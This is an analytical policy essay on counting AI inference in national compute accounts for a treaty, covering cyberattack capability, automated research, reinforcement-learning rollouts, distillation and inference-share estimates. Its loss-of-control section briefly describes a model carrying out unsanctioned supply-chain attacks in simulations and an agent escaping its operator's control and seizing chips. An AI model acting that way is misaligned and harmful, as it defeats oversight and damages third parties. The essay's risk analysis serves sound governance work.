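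However, a model that has failed every attempt may still have some chance of success. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 78% chance of failing twelve times in a row, yet it would succeed about 20 times in a thousand attempts. Extra copies make the most difference when a model succeeds rarely but not never. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's easier 32-step network attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. At that rate, an attacker who ran ten copies would have a 97% chance of at least one success, provided that the first failures did not alert anyone.

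### Automated research

Agents that do AI research add to risk mainly by speeding up the development of more capable models. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of their research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users.

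The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, the same amount as 14 typical Zero Energy runs. Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about once a month. That rate cannot last long, because it would mean a 4,096-fold increase in a year.

Research speeds up less than agent use grows. Suppose that all of a laboratory's tasks take a person equally long, and that agents do 46% of them instantly. Researchers still have to do the other 54%, so the laboratory can work at most 1.85 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54), however many agents it runs. At March's success rate, the limit would have been 1.3 times. Running more copies raises the limit only if repeated attempts turn some failures into successes, while a better model raises it directly. This calculation is crude. Researchers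 presumably hand over the tasks that suit agents best, which would make the true limit lower. But agents can also try ideas that nobody would have had time for, which could push the gain above the limit, although many of those ideas need experiments that use the same chips as the agents.

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI was creating new dangers by speeding up the company's work. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory.

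One reason to count inference in a national account is that research agents can help produce a more dangerous model, even if they never attack anything themselves. But the amount of inference is a poor measure of how much they contribute, because a laboratory with a better model could get more research done with fewer operations.

### Loss of control and fraud

Agents can also do harm that nobody asked for. AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks tamper with software that other people will later install. The expected number of ordinary accidents is the rate per agent multiplied by the number of agents. If an agent did something seriously harmful once in a million days, 4 million agents would do so about four times a day.

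Accidents involving AI agents might happen in clusters. Copies of a model have the same weights and therefore the same faults, so a misleading web page or a bad software update could set off the same mistake in thousands of agents at once. Human supervisors could handle four unrelated incidents a day much more easily than several thousand in an hour, so harm could grow faster than the number of agents.

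The number of running agents matters less in the most feared case, where an agent deliberately escapes its operator's control. One agent would be enough, and its success would depend mostly on its ability and the security around it. After escaping, it would need chips to run more copies of itself, so the spare computing capacity it could access would affect how many it could run.

Fraud is nearly the opposite, because a modest model may be good enough and the damage depends on how many people it reaches. If a swindler talks to each victim separately, the number of possible conversations grows in proportion to the number of running agents. For short chats, the top row of the earlier table gives about 170 agents per chip, and one chip could keep up even more conversations because victims take time to reply. Eventually the number of conversations is limited by how many people are willing to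 listen.

Propaganda can spread without more inference, since one convincing picture can reach millions of people. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a study in which American adults recognised images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney as artificial about 71% of the time. For images from models released since 2025, the figure was 54%, hardly better than guessing. Better models caused this drop, which would have been the same if each model had produced only a few images. The study did not measure whether the images changed anyone's mind.

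### Memory bandwidth and the growth of capacity

Where harm grows with the number of agents, an account needs to include how fast the capacity to run them is growing. Counts of H100-equivalents probably understate that growth because they leave out memory.

To write each token, the chips must fetch the model's weights from memory. *Memory bandwidth* is the amount of data they can fetch per second. At 4-bit precision, Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 gigabytes, and a rack of GB200s can move 576 terabytes per second, so fetching all the weights once takes about 0.9 milliseconds. If the rack is serving only one user, the arithmetic for the token takes less than a thousandth of that time, and the processors are idle for the rest.

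Operators serve hundreds of users together so that the chips can fetch the model's weights once and write a token for every user. But the chips also store a record of each conversation and have to fetch each record separately. In Epoch AI's model, the record for a conversation of 8,500 tokens takes up about 0.28 gigabytes. It grows in proportion to the conversation's length, so at 128,000 tokens it would take up about 4 gigabytes. Agents tend to have long conversations, so faster memory can help them more than faster arithmetic.

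Epoch AI therefore developed an index that also accounts for chips' memory and the links between them. Li (2026) describes the index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined it with chip sales to get the November 2026 growth figures given earlier, 4.6-fold for agents and 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. On these figures, capacity to run agents grew about 1.8 times as much as a count of H100-equivalents would suggest. If both rates continued for three years, the difference would reach a factor of 5.5.

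Epoch AI's other estimates make the size of the gap less certain. Epoch AI found that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips had been growing 4.1-fold a year (range 4.0 to 4.5). Those figures cover chips shipped since 2022, some of which may never have been switched on. In May 2026, however, *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, the same rate as computing capacity. In its model, arithmetic becomes the limit in the long run because it grows more slowly than bandwidth. If that estimate is right, H100-equivalents would not understate the growth of inference capacity. The November index is more relevant to agents because it was built to compare how well different chips run inference, but it covers only one year of growth.

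An account can also overstate capacity. A rack of GB300s does 50% more 4-bit operations per second than a rack of GB200s but has the same memory bandwidth, so an account based on 4-bit speed would credit the newer rack with 50% more capacity even for work limited by bandwidth. Correcting every chip count by one fixed factor would not solve the problem, because *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that the balance between arithmetic and memory varies widely between chatbots, agents that operate a computer, and other uses. A treaty body could instead record each chip's memory size and bandwidth along with its speed.

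### Harmless use and redirection

People use most of this capacity for harmless things, such as summarising search results, drafting letters and writing software, and this is the obvious objection to counting all of it. Google said in 2026 that it was processing about 1.2 billion tokens per second, about a quarter of one estimate of the world total. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, according to Epoch AI, which is enough for 600,000 attacks on a simulated network at 100 million tokens each. If a state's duties rose with every token, they would mostly reflect how much office work its people did with AI.

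Some inference also reduces risk. Agents can find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them, and a state that used a large fleet for this would raise its inference total while making other countries safer. Counting each operation against that state would discourage the work. But the benefit depends on how quickly people install the repairs. The Firefox attacks, for example, started from published fixes that users did not yet have.

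So far, more capacity has not clearly led to more damage. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites Epoch AI data from October 2026 showing that cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5. This is some evidence against the simplest argument, that more agents must mean more harm. The data cover a short period and predate the release of GPT-6.2 Astra.

The usual reply is that a state can redirect its capacity quickly. The same model on the same chips can look for flaws to repair or flaws to exploit, depending on its instructions. Suppose a state with a million chips diverted 0.1% of them, or 1,000 chips, from office work to attacks. At four agents per chip, it could run 4,000 agents at once. If each run took 15.4 hours, they would complete about 6,200 runs a day. This assumes that the attacking model needs no more computing power than Kimi K2.6. If it needed ten times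 as much, the state would have to divert 1% of its chips, which is still too few for most office workers to notice.

Redirection is harder than it sounds because the state needs a model that is capable enough and will carry out the attacks. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards switched off, which ordinary OpenAI customers cannot do. A government that has a model's weights, or can give orders to the company that has them, is in a much stronger position than one whose citizens use a foreign service over the internet. Open models narrow the difference, though they are some months behind.

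The reply also applies to more chips than its supporters may want. If present use matters little because a state can change it within hours, then chips that are training a model or standing idle are as much of a concern as chips used to write letters. This is a reason to count a state's whole chip stock, but not to measure how many inference operations the state performed last year.

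## Where training ends and inference begins

A treaty that counted training and exempted inference would need a line between the two. It could draw the line by what the chips do, since only training involves a backward pass and changes to the weights, or by whether the work helps to build a model or puts a finished one to use. When a developer first trains a language model on a large body of text (*pre-training*), the work counts as training under both tests. But developers also run models to make better ones, and that work is inference under the first test and training under the second.

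### Inference inside reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts its weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Reasoning models owe much of their ability to this method. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe a loop with these steps:

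1. The software picks a batch of tasks, such as mathematics problems. This takes almost no computation.
2. The current model makes several attempts at each task. Each attempt is a *rollout*. The chips run the model forward with fixed weights, using the same kind of software that serves customers, so this step is inference.
3. A checking program or another model scores the attempts. If a model does the scoring, this step is inference too.
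4. The software compares the scores and changes the weights. Only this step is training in the physical sense.
5. The software copies the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts, and the next round begins.

A common method for step 4 compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, while the other six score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so the update makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task, although the eight attempts took as much computation as any others.

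Rollouts usually take up most of the time in each round. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and over 90%. In their own tests the share was 49%, and 58% when the model reasoned for longer. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports an average of 64% for a 7-billion-weight model, and *SortedRL* (2026) gives 70% as an example for attempts of up to 16,000 tokens. Some of this time is spent waiting for the slowest attempts. In one round that *EfficientRollout* describes, 99% of the attempts finished within 30 seconds, but the last one took about 123 seconds.

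The share looks different in FLOP. By the rule of thumb given earlier, generating a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains on a fraction f of the tokens it generates, the rollouts' share of all operations is:

2 ÷ (2 + 6f)

By this formula, rollouts take 25% of the operations if the developer uses every token, 40% if it uses half and 77% if it uses a tenth. The formula leaves out prompts and any scoring models. A developer that uses every token could still spend 70% of its chip time on rollouts, because chips do much less arithmetic per second when they generate text. Most of this work would then count as inference if measured in chip-hours, but as training if measured in FLOP.

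Reinforcement learning can take up most of a small project's chip time. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes two models that developers adapted to reason in Cantonese. The main reinforcement learning stage took 1,697 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip), compared with a combined 327 for continued pre-training, fine-tuning on examples and training on preferences. Rollouts, which are inference, took 81% of the time in a typical round for the smaller model and 87% for the larger, so at least two thirds of the project's chip time went to inference. These figures exclude another 775 GPU-hours of failed attempts and the original pre-training of the models that the developers started from.

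When a company trains a large model from scratch, pre-training has usually taken most of the compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on examples added only about 1% to the pre-training compute of Meta's Llama 3 405B. But they cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute for post-training, the stages after pre-training. They say they would not have expected such a shift a year earlier.

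The difference could be large for a national account. If a state with a million chips used them all for reinforcement learning, and rollouts took 70% of the chip time, a rule based on physical type would class the work of 700,000 chips as inference, even though the state only trains models.

### Synthetic data and distillation

*Synthetic data* is text or other material that a model produces for training. Erben and colleagues point out that it requires compute at three stages: training the model that writes the data, running that model, and training the new model on the result. Only the second stage, running the model that writes the data, is inference.

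Developers often generate many samples and keep the best. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on 10. If the model generating the samples is the same size as the model trained on them, and training uses each sample once, the formula for rollouts applies with f = 0.1. Inference then makes up 77% of the operations.

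In *distillation*, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually more capable. The student gains ability that its own training compute does not reflect. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, give DeepSeek-V3 as an example. Its widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs DeepSeek used to train V3.

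A developer can train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model it doesn't own. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. If each exchange was a 1,000-token answer from a model with 100 billion active weights, producing them all took about 2.6e21 FLOP. A training run of 1e26 FLOP takes about 38,000 times as much. Adding this inference to MiniMax's total would hardly change it, because most of the computation behind the answers went into training Claude.

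### Ord's argument about inference during training

Ord's argument against training thresholds concerns models that customers run for longer after release. In his 2025 essay, he also considers what happens if laboratories use the extra inference to train their next models.

In the simple version, a laboratory lets a reasoning model spend a long time on problems with checkable answers, such as proofs and computer programs. It keeps the good solutions and adds them to a new model's pre-training data. It could also put essays through several rounds of editing and keep only the best, or have the model grade existing human texts and discard the poor ones. Ord thinks this would mainly let developers keep scaling up pre-training after high-quality human text runs short.

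The more ambitious version repeats two steps for as long as each round brings a gain. Amplification improves a model's answers by letting it compute for longer. Distillation then trains a new model to give the improved answers without the long computation. The laboratory amplifies this new model in the next round.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself in rounds of 25,000 games, using a search through possible moves to improve its play. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it could beat that version 100 games to none. Progress levelled off after 40 days and 4.9 million games, or about 196 rounds. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search used about 5.4e13 FLOP per move and that training on that move used 1e11. By those figures,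 inference made up 99.8% of the computation, so counting only the compute used to change the weights would have missed nearly all of it.

The evidence that laboratories train language models like this is circumstantial. Ord mentions suggestions that OpenAI trained its o3 model using many runs of o1, but does not confirm them. Developers did have a motive, since larger pre-training runs were bringing only modest gains, according to unnamed employees of leading laboratories who spoke to reporters. Court documents also show that Meta's Llama 3 team considered a pirated library of books essential for matching the best models. The small proof-writing model QED-Nano, which learned partly from a much larger model's proofs, shows that one round of distillation can work well in a narrow field.

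None of this shows that many rounds would work for general ability. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, which most tasks lack. Ord warns that the process might level off quickly, need ever larger models, take too long per round, or work only in fields such as mathematics and programming.

Even a simple distinction between training and inference is awkward to apply in a national account, because the same reasoning model can do the same computation on the same problem whether the answer goes to a customer or is used for training.

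### Experiments, evaluations and research agents

Before the final training run that produces a released model, a company tries out ideas at various scales, generates data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu compared spending on final training runs with all spending on compute for research and development, which excludes the cost of serving customers.

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
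|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, disclosed their totals when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's training FLOP, the fraction of peak speed the chips probably reached, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

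These shares measure spending. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so they probably account for a larger share of operations. If they used chips twice as efficiently as everything else, they would account for 17.5% of OpenAI's operations and 37% of MiniMax's. Counting only final runs would still miss most development compute. A treaty body also could not correct for this with a single multiplier, because total spending was about four times the cost of the final runs at MiniMax and ten times at OpenAI.

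Denain and Wu do not divide the remainder into training and inference. Small-scale experiments and abandoned models consist mostly of training operations, so an account of all training operations would include them even though a count of released models would not. Evaluations are inference because they involve running a model on test questions. A developer may use them to decide how to train the next version or to find out whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

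Agents that write code and monitor experiments for AI researchers also run inference, and this use has grown a great deal since 2024, the year OpenAI's figures cover. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026. At that rate, a thousand researchers would use $600 million in 250 working days. That is more than the roughly $500 million OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024, although the $600 million is based on list prices, which overstate what the computation costs OpenAI.

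California's SB 53 already requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Neither duty depends on how many operations the models perform.

### What existing rules put in the training total

The training compute totals in current law already include some inference. Recital 111 of the European AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. In its guidelines, the European Commission asks developers to count, as a general rule, all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, and to estimate the total to within 30%. This includes computation used to generate synthetic data that the developer keeps private, even the samples it discards. By the same logic, the rollouts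 a model generates during reinforcement learning also count.

The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. A developer might therefore lower its compute total by publishing its synthetic data. The Commission also exempts evaluations, safety testing, the training of teacher models and exploratory research.

The research exemption covers compute that improves a model only through what humans learn from it. It is unclear whether this includes compute used by an agent that runs an experiment, draws the lesson and changes the training code by itself. Under the Commission's general rule, that compute would seem to count, since it contributes to the next model without a human learning anything.

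Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test, under which computation counts if it directly updates the final model's weights or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. Rollouts and AlphaGo Zero's games pass this test. The test excludes synthetic data that could equally train other models, although they acknowledge that recital 111 suggests such data should count. Developers would not have to track minor activities in detail if these together made up less than 20% of total computation.

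Under SB 53's shorter definition, the total must include compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Rollouts presumably count as part of reinforcement learning, but the definition does not mention synthetic data, teacher models or experiments.

Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a developer uses to produce the final system, including compute for teacher models and discarded attempts. They would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, and existing open resources, unless the developer itself released them shortly before. It is less clear whether basic research should count, so they would require itemised reports that an auditor can check. They credited the Commission's draft guidelines with counting teacher models, but the final version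 exempts the training of those models, which leaves open what they call the "distillation loophole".

The table applies the four rules to an invented project, with computation in units of 1e25 FLOP.

| Activity | Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | SB 53 | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and later weight updates | 6 | counts | counts | counts | counts |
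| Rollouts | 2 | counts | counts | presumably counts | counts |
| Private, reusable synthetic data | 2 | counts | exempt | not mentioned | counts |
| Training the developer's own teacher model | 10 | exempt | exempt | not mentioned | counts |
| Discarded experiments | 5 | exempt | exempt | not mentioned | counts |
| **Total** | **25** | **10** | **8** | **at least 8** | **25** |

The totals differ by a factor of about three for the same project, so states would have to agree on a definition before they could compare their figures.

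A national account could avoid some of these disputes, because all four rules were designed for single models or developers. If a teacher has three students, and each student's total includes the teacher's training, adding up the totals counts that training three times, though the state's chips did it only once. An account that added up operations directly would include the teacher's training in the year it took place, whatever the developer did with the teacher afterwards. This doesn't help when the teacher is abroad, as in MiniMax's case, because the two states would have to agree on which of them is responsible for the computation.

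### Physical type or purpose

Classifying compute by physical type doesn't require knowing why an operator ran a model. The classification also never needs revising, because how the output of a forward pass is used later doesn't affect it. But the rule would exempt rollouts, synthetic data generation and research agents, which all help create more capable models. It would also reward developers for generating more data and discarding most of it, because the compute used to generate the discarded data would not count.

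Sorting by purpose would include this work, but it relies on records of what each job was for, and the purpose can change later. Suppose a company answers a billion customer questions this year and trains a new model on the best answers next year. The computation was customer service when it ran, but it has since become synthetic data generation. A treaty would have to revise the earlier year's total, count the computation in the year of reuse, or ignore it. Ignoring it would give developers a reason to produce their training data through customer services.

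An accounting scheme could limit disputes by adapting Erben and colleagues' principle that computation counts unless it meets the conditions for an exemption. All inference by an AI developer would then count as development unless the developer could show that the inference had served customers. This would place the burden of proof on the party that has the records, but it would not settle whether an inspector could check those records against what the chips did.

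For an account that includes only training, the choice between the two tests would have these results:

| Activity | Physical type | Purpose | Counts by physical type? | Counts by purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Training | Build a model | Yes | Yes |
| Rollouts | Inference | Produce training data | No | Yes |
| Scoring rollouts with a model | Inference | Guide weight updates | No | Yes |
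| Weight updates in reinforcement learning | Training | Improve a model | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | Inference | Produce training data | No | Yes |
| Training a teacher model | Training | Build a model that helps to train others | Yes | Yes |
| Running a teacher for a student | Inference | Transfer ability to another model | No | Yes |
| Experiments and abandoned models | Mostly training | Find out what works | Mostly | Yes |
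| Evaluations that guide development | Inference | Improve the next version | No | Yes |
| Tests done only for safety | Inference | Find and reduce risks | No | No, if the treaty exempts safety work |
| Agents doing AI research | Inference | Develop better models | No | Yes |
| Answering customers | Inference | Provide a service | No | No |
| Customer answers later reused for training | Inference | First a service, then training data | No | Only after reuse |

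## How much AI compute goes to inference

The more AI compute goes to inference, the more an account misses by leaving it out, but nobody measures inference's share directly. Published estimates of that share for 2025 range from 5% of compute spending at one Chinese developer to 90% of all the energy AI uses. Much of the spread arises because some analysts counted dollars and others power or energy, and some covered one company while others covered the whole world.

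### Company accounts

OpenAI is the best-documented case, though estimates vary by source. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides OpenAI's 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference for customers. The R&D share was larger in 2024. Reported spending is consistent with the 2025 split. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing that year, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and Sacra, a firm that analyses technology companies, puts OpenAI's inference costs at $8.4 billion, or 52% of that total.

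OpenAI's audited accounts suggest a smaller share. Zitron published figures from them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified them. In 2025 the company spent $19.18 billion on research and development and $7.5 billion on "cost of revenue", the cost of providing what it sells. Counting the first as development and the second as inference would make inference 28% of the two combined, but research budgets include salaries. Payments to Microsoft, which rents computing power to OpenAI, are probably a better guide. OpenAI paid it $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion for cost of revenue, which makes inference 36%. Some of the remaining gap may be due to bookkeeping. For example, a company could book the cost of answering free users under another heading, and these totals don't show where OpenAI put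 it.

The reported figures probably also leave out the compute that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models to its own customers. In Epoch AI's high estimate, this compute equals about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. All of it is inference, so if inference were half of OpenAI's own compute, including Microsoft's would raise the share from 50% to 60% (75 units out of 125).

For Anthropic, Epoch AI estimates that development took $4.1 billion of compute in 2025 and inference $2.7 billion, or 40% of the total. The first number comes from press reports. Epoch AI derived the second from projected revenue of $4.5 billion and a reported gross margin of 40%, which means that providing the service used up the other 60% of revenue:

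$4.5 billion × (1 − 0.40) = $2.7 billion

This estimate counts the whole cost of the service as compute, so it may be slightly too high. Anthropic's figures, unlike OpenAI's, should include inference that customers buy through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because Anthropic pays for that compute itself.

Inference was a much smaller part of compute spending at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, both of which had little revenue. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on compute for development and $38 million on inference, so inference was 21% of the total. In the first half of the year, Z.ai spent $183 million on development and $9 million on inference, which made inference 5%.

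Anthropic's October 2026 filing to list its shares reports a single line for "compute and infrastructure", so it doesn't replace the press reports with an official split. According to Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, this line came to $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and includes spending beyond serving customers. Revenue in that quarter was $16.96 billion. If Anthropic's gross margin was between 40% and 80%, serving customers cost between $3.4 billion and $10.2 billion, which is from 34% of the compute line to slightly more than all of it. The filing therefore barely narrows the range. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) call for the American securities regulator to ask for more detail. They note that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the big cloud companies' marketplaces, but that Anthropic does not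 disclose how much it pays each of them.

### Estimates for the whole world

The often-repeated figure of 47% for inference's share comes from McKinsey's *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies*, published in December 2025. McKinsey estimates demand for data-centre capacity in gigawatts, based on the power that the buildings can supply. It estimates 20.9 gigawatts for inference and 23.1 for training in 2025, and forecasts 93.3 and 62.2 in 2030, which would raise inference's share to 60%. Inference here includes recommendation engines, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see. The numbers come from McKinsey's own demand model, and the article does not explain how the model divides power between the two uses.

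Inference's share of power can differ from its share of computing capacity because newer chips do more computation per watt. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 uses about 1,453 watts once installed in a server with its supporting equipment. A GB200 uses 2,090 watts but has the capacity of 2.53 H100s, so a gigawatt of GB200s has about 1.76 times the capacity of a gigawatt of H100s. McKinsey notes that operators can move older hardware to inference. If all inference ran on H100s and all training on GB200s, McKinsey's 47% share of power for inference would be only 34% of capacity in H100-equivalents. If inference ran on GB200s and training on H100s, it would be 61%.

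The highest estimate is in a United Nations University report, *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, in which Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026) put inference at 80% to 90% of AI's total energy use. They did not measure this share themselves but cite a 2025 study by Jegham and colleagues. That study examines the energy, water and carbon footprint of running language models, not how the world's AI energy is split between training and use.

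Their other figures suggest how the share can get so high. They estimate that ChatGPT's text prompts use about 383 gigawatt-hours a year and that training a model like GPT-5 takes about 100, which makes inference 79% of the combined energy. However, final training runs were only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on development compute in 2024. If energy use followed spending, all the development work would take about 1,040 gigawatt-hours, and inference would fall to 27%. That is too low for OpenAI because it leaves out images, coding agents and business customers. But the share can change by 50 points depending on whether the comparison includes experiments and abandoned models. A share of 80% to 90% is more believable for the lifetime of one popular model than for AI as a whole.

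These analysts also disagree on how much of the world's data-centre activity is AI. Aczel and colleagues put it at about 20% of electricity use in 2025. In McKinsey's model, training and inference together make up 53% of capacity. JLL's *2026 Global Data Centre Outlook* puts AI at about a quarter of workloads and attributes most of the demand to training. JLL is a property firm with a commercial interest in new data centres.

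Gartner, a market research company, expects customers to spend $23.3 billion on cloud computing for inference in 2026 and $19.0 billion on training, which would make inference 55% of the total. *推理时代，中国算力的机会在哪里* (2026), an article on the opportunities that inference offers China's computing industry, reports these figures and a forecast of 59% for 2027. Gartner's figures cover only part of the spending on AI compute, since their total of about $42 billion is less than the $50 billion that OpenAI alone planned to spend on compute in 2026.

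Chip sellers also describe a shift to inference, but they are promoting their products. The same article reports Intel's view that data centres need one ordinary processor for every eight AI chips in training, one for every four in inference, and perhaps one for every AI chip when running agents. Intel sells ordinary processors, and its ratios don't measure how many AI chips do each kind of work.

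The table sets the main estimates side by side.

| Estimate | Inference share | Measured in | Who is covered | Recommender systems | Research rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025, reported cloud spending | 52% | Dollars | One company, probably without Microsoft's sales of its models | Not relevant | Presumably development |
| OpenAI, 2025, payments to Microsoft | 36% | Dollars | One company and one supplier | Not relevant | Presumably development |
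| Anthropic, 2025 | 40% | Dollars | One company, with sales through cloud partners | Not relevant | Presumably development |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 21% | Dollars | One company | Not relevant | Presumably development |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 5% | Dollars | One company | Not relevant | Presumably development |
| McKinsey, 2025 | 47% | Power capacity | World | Inference | Not stated |
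| Gartner, 2026 forecast | 55% | Dollars | Cloud AI computing | Not stated | Not stated |
| Aczel and colleagues | 80–90% | Energy | World | Not stated | Not stated |

None of these estimates counts operations, and a count of operations would probably give inference a smaller share. Because chips that run a model often wait for data from memory, they tend to reach a lower fraction of their peak speed in inference than in training. Suppose they reach 10% in inference and 40% in training. If a state's chips spend half their time on each, inference accounts for only 20% of the operations:

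(0.5 × 10%) ÷ (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40%) = 20%

### Whether the share is rising

Most of the evidence suggests that inference's share of AI compute is rising. At OpenAI, research and inference were about even in 2025, after research took more the year before, and the cruder ratio from the audited accounts rose from 25% to 28%. McKinsey expects inference capacity to grow by 35% a year until 2030 and training capacity by 22%. If those rates were constant, inference capacity would match training capacity in 2026. JLL thinks inference could overtake training in 2027.

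McKinsey cautions that better chips, smaller models and limits on power and permits could hold growth in inference to between 4% and 7% a year. Inference would then reach 25 to 29 gigawatts in 2030, and if training still reached 62 gigawatts, the inference share would fall to about 30%. A fall that steep is unlikely, because limits on power would presumably slow training as well, but the forecast of a 60% share depends on demand growing faster than efficiency.

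OpenAI's plans for 2026 suggest that inference will take a smaller share of its compute spending, contrary to most forecasts. Sacra projects that the company's inference will cost $14.1 billion that year, which is 28% of the $50 billion planned for all compute and well below the 2025 share. The two figures come from different sources and may not use the same accounting, so this is weak evidence of an actual fall. Competition could still lead developers to keep spending heavily on research, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and believes the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

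Total inference can grow quickly even if its share of compute shrinks. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the share Anthropic spends on inference halved over a year, its spending on inference would still double.

### The rest of the world's chips

Even perfect figures for the leading developers would not show how most of the world's AI chips are used. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Only about 12 to 16 million of these were probably running, because installation takes time. Epoch AI concluded in May that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of this running capacity.

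Its September estimates for the same date, in H100-equivalents, are:

| Developer | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The middle estimates add up to 6.1 million chips. That is 38% of the chips in operation worldwide if there were 16 million, but 51% if there were only 12 million, so whether the share is less than half depends on how quickly companies install the chips they buy.

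Little is known about what the other chips do. Epoch AI names smaller developers, companies that run open models, and systems for images, biology and robotics as likely users, but gives no breakdown. Recommender systems probably account for a large part. Outside analysts thought that Meta, which owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute, used about half of its chips for recommenders and half for advanced AI in mid-2025. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute and used around half of that for its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Google's own models.

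Including or excluding recommender systems can change the measured inference share more than any measurement error. Suppose a company uses half its chips for recommenders and splits the other half evenly between developing and running language models. Its inference share is 50% if recommenders are excluded, and about 75% if they are included and do almost only inference. Epoch AI tries to exclude them from its figures for Google DeepMind and Meta, while McKinsey includes them, and treaty drafters would have to decide whether to count them. Many recommenders are now large networks of the same general type as language models and run on the same chips, but most people who worry about AI agents don't have recommenders in mind.

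A developer's accounts also combine its computing in every country, some of it in data centres that other firms own. No company in these estimates reports its inference share by country.

### Official statistics

No government appears to publish how its country's AI chips are divided between training and inference. China comes closest, because its National Data Administration counts the tokens that AI models process each day. The Chinese article on inference, citing the agency, reports that the daily average rose from about 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026.

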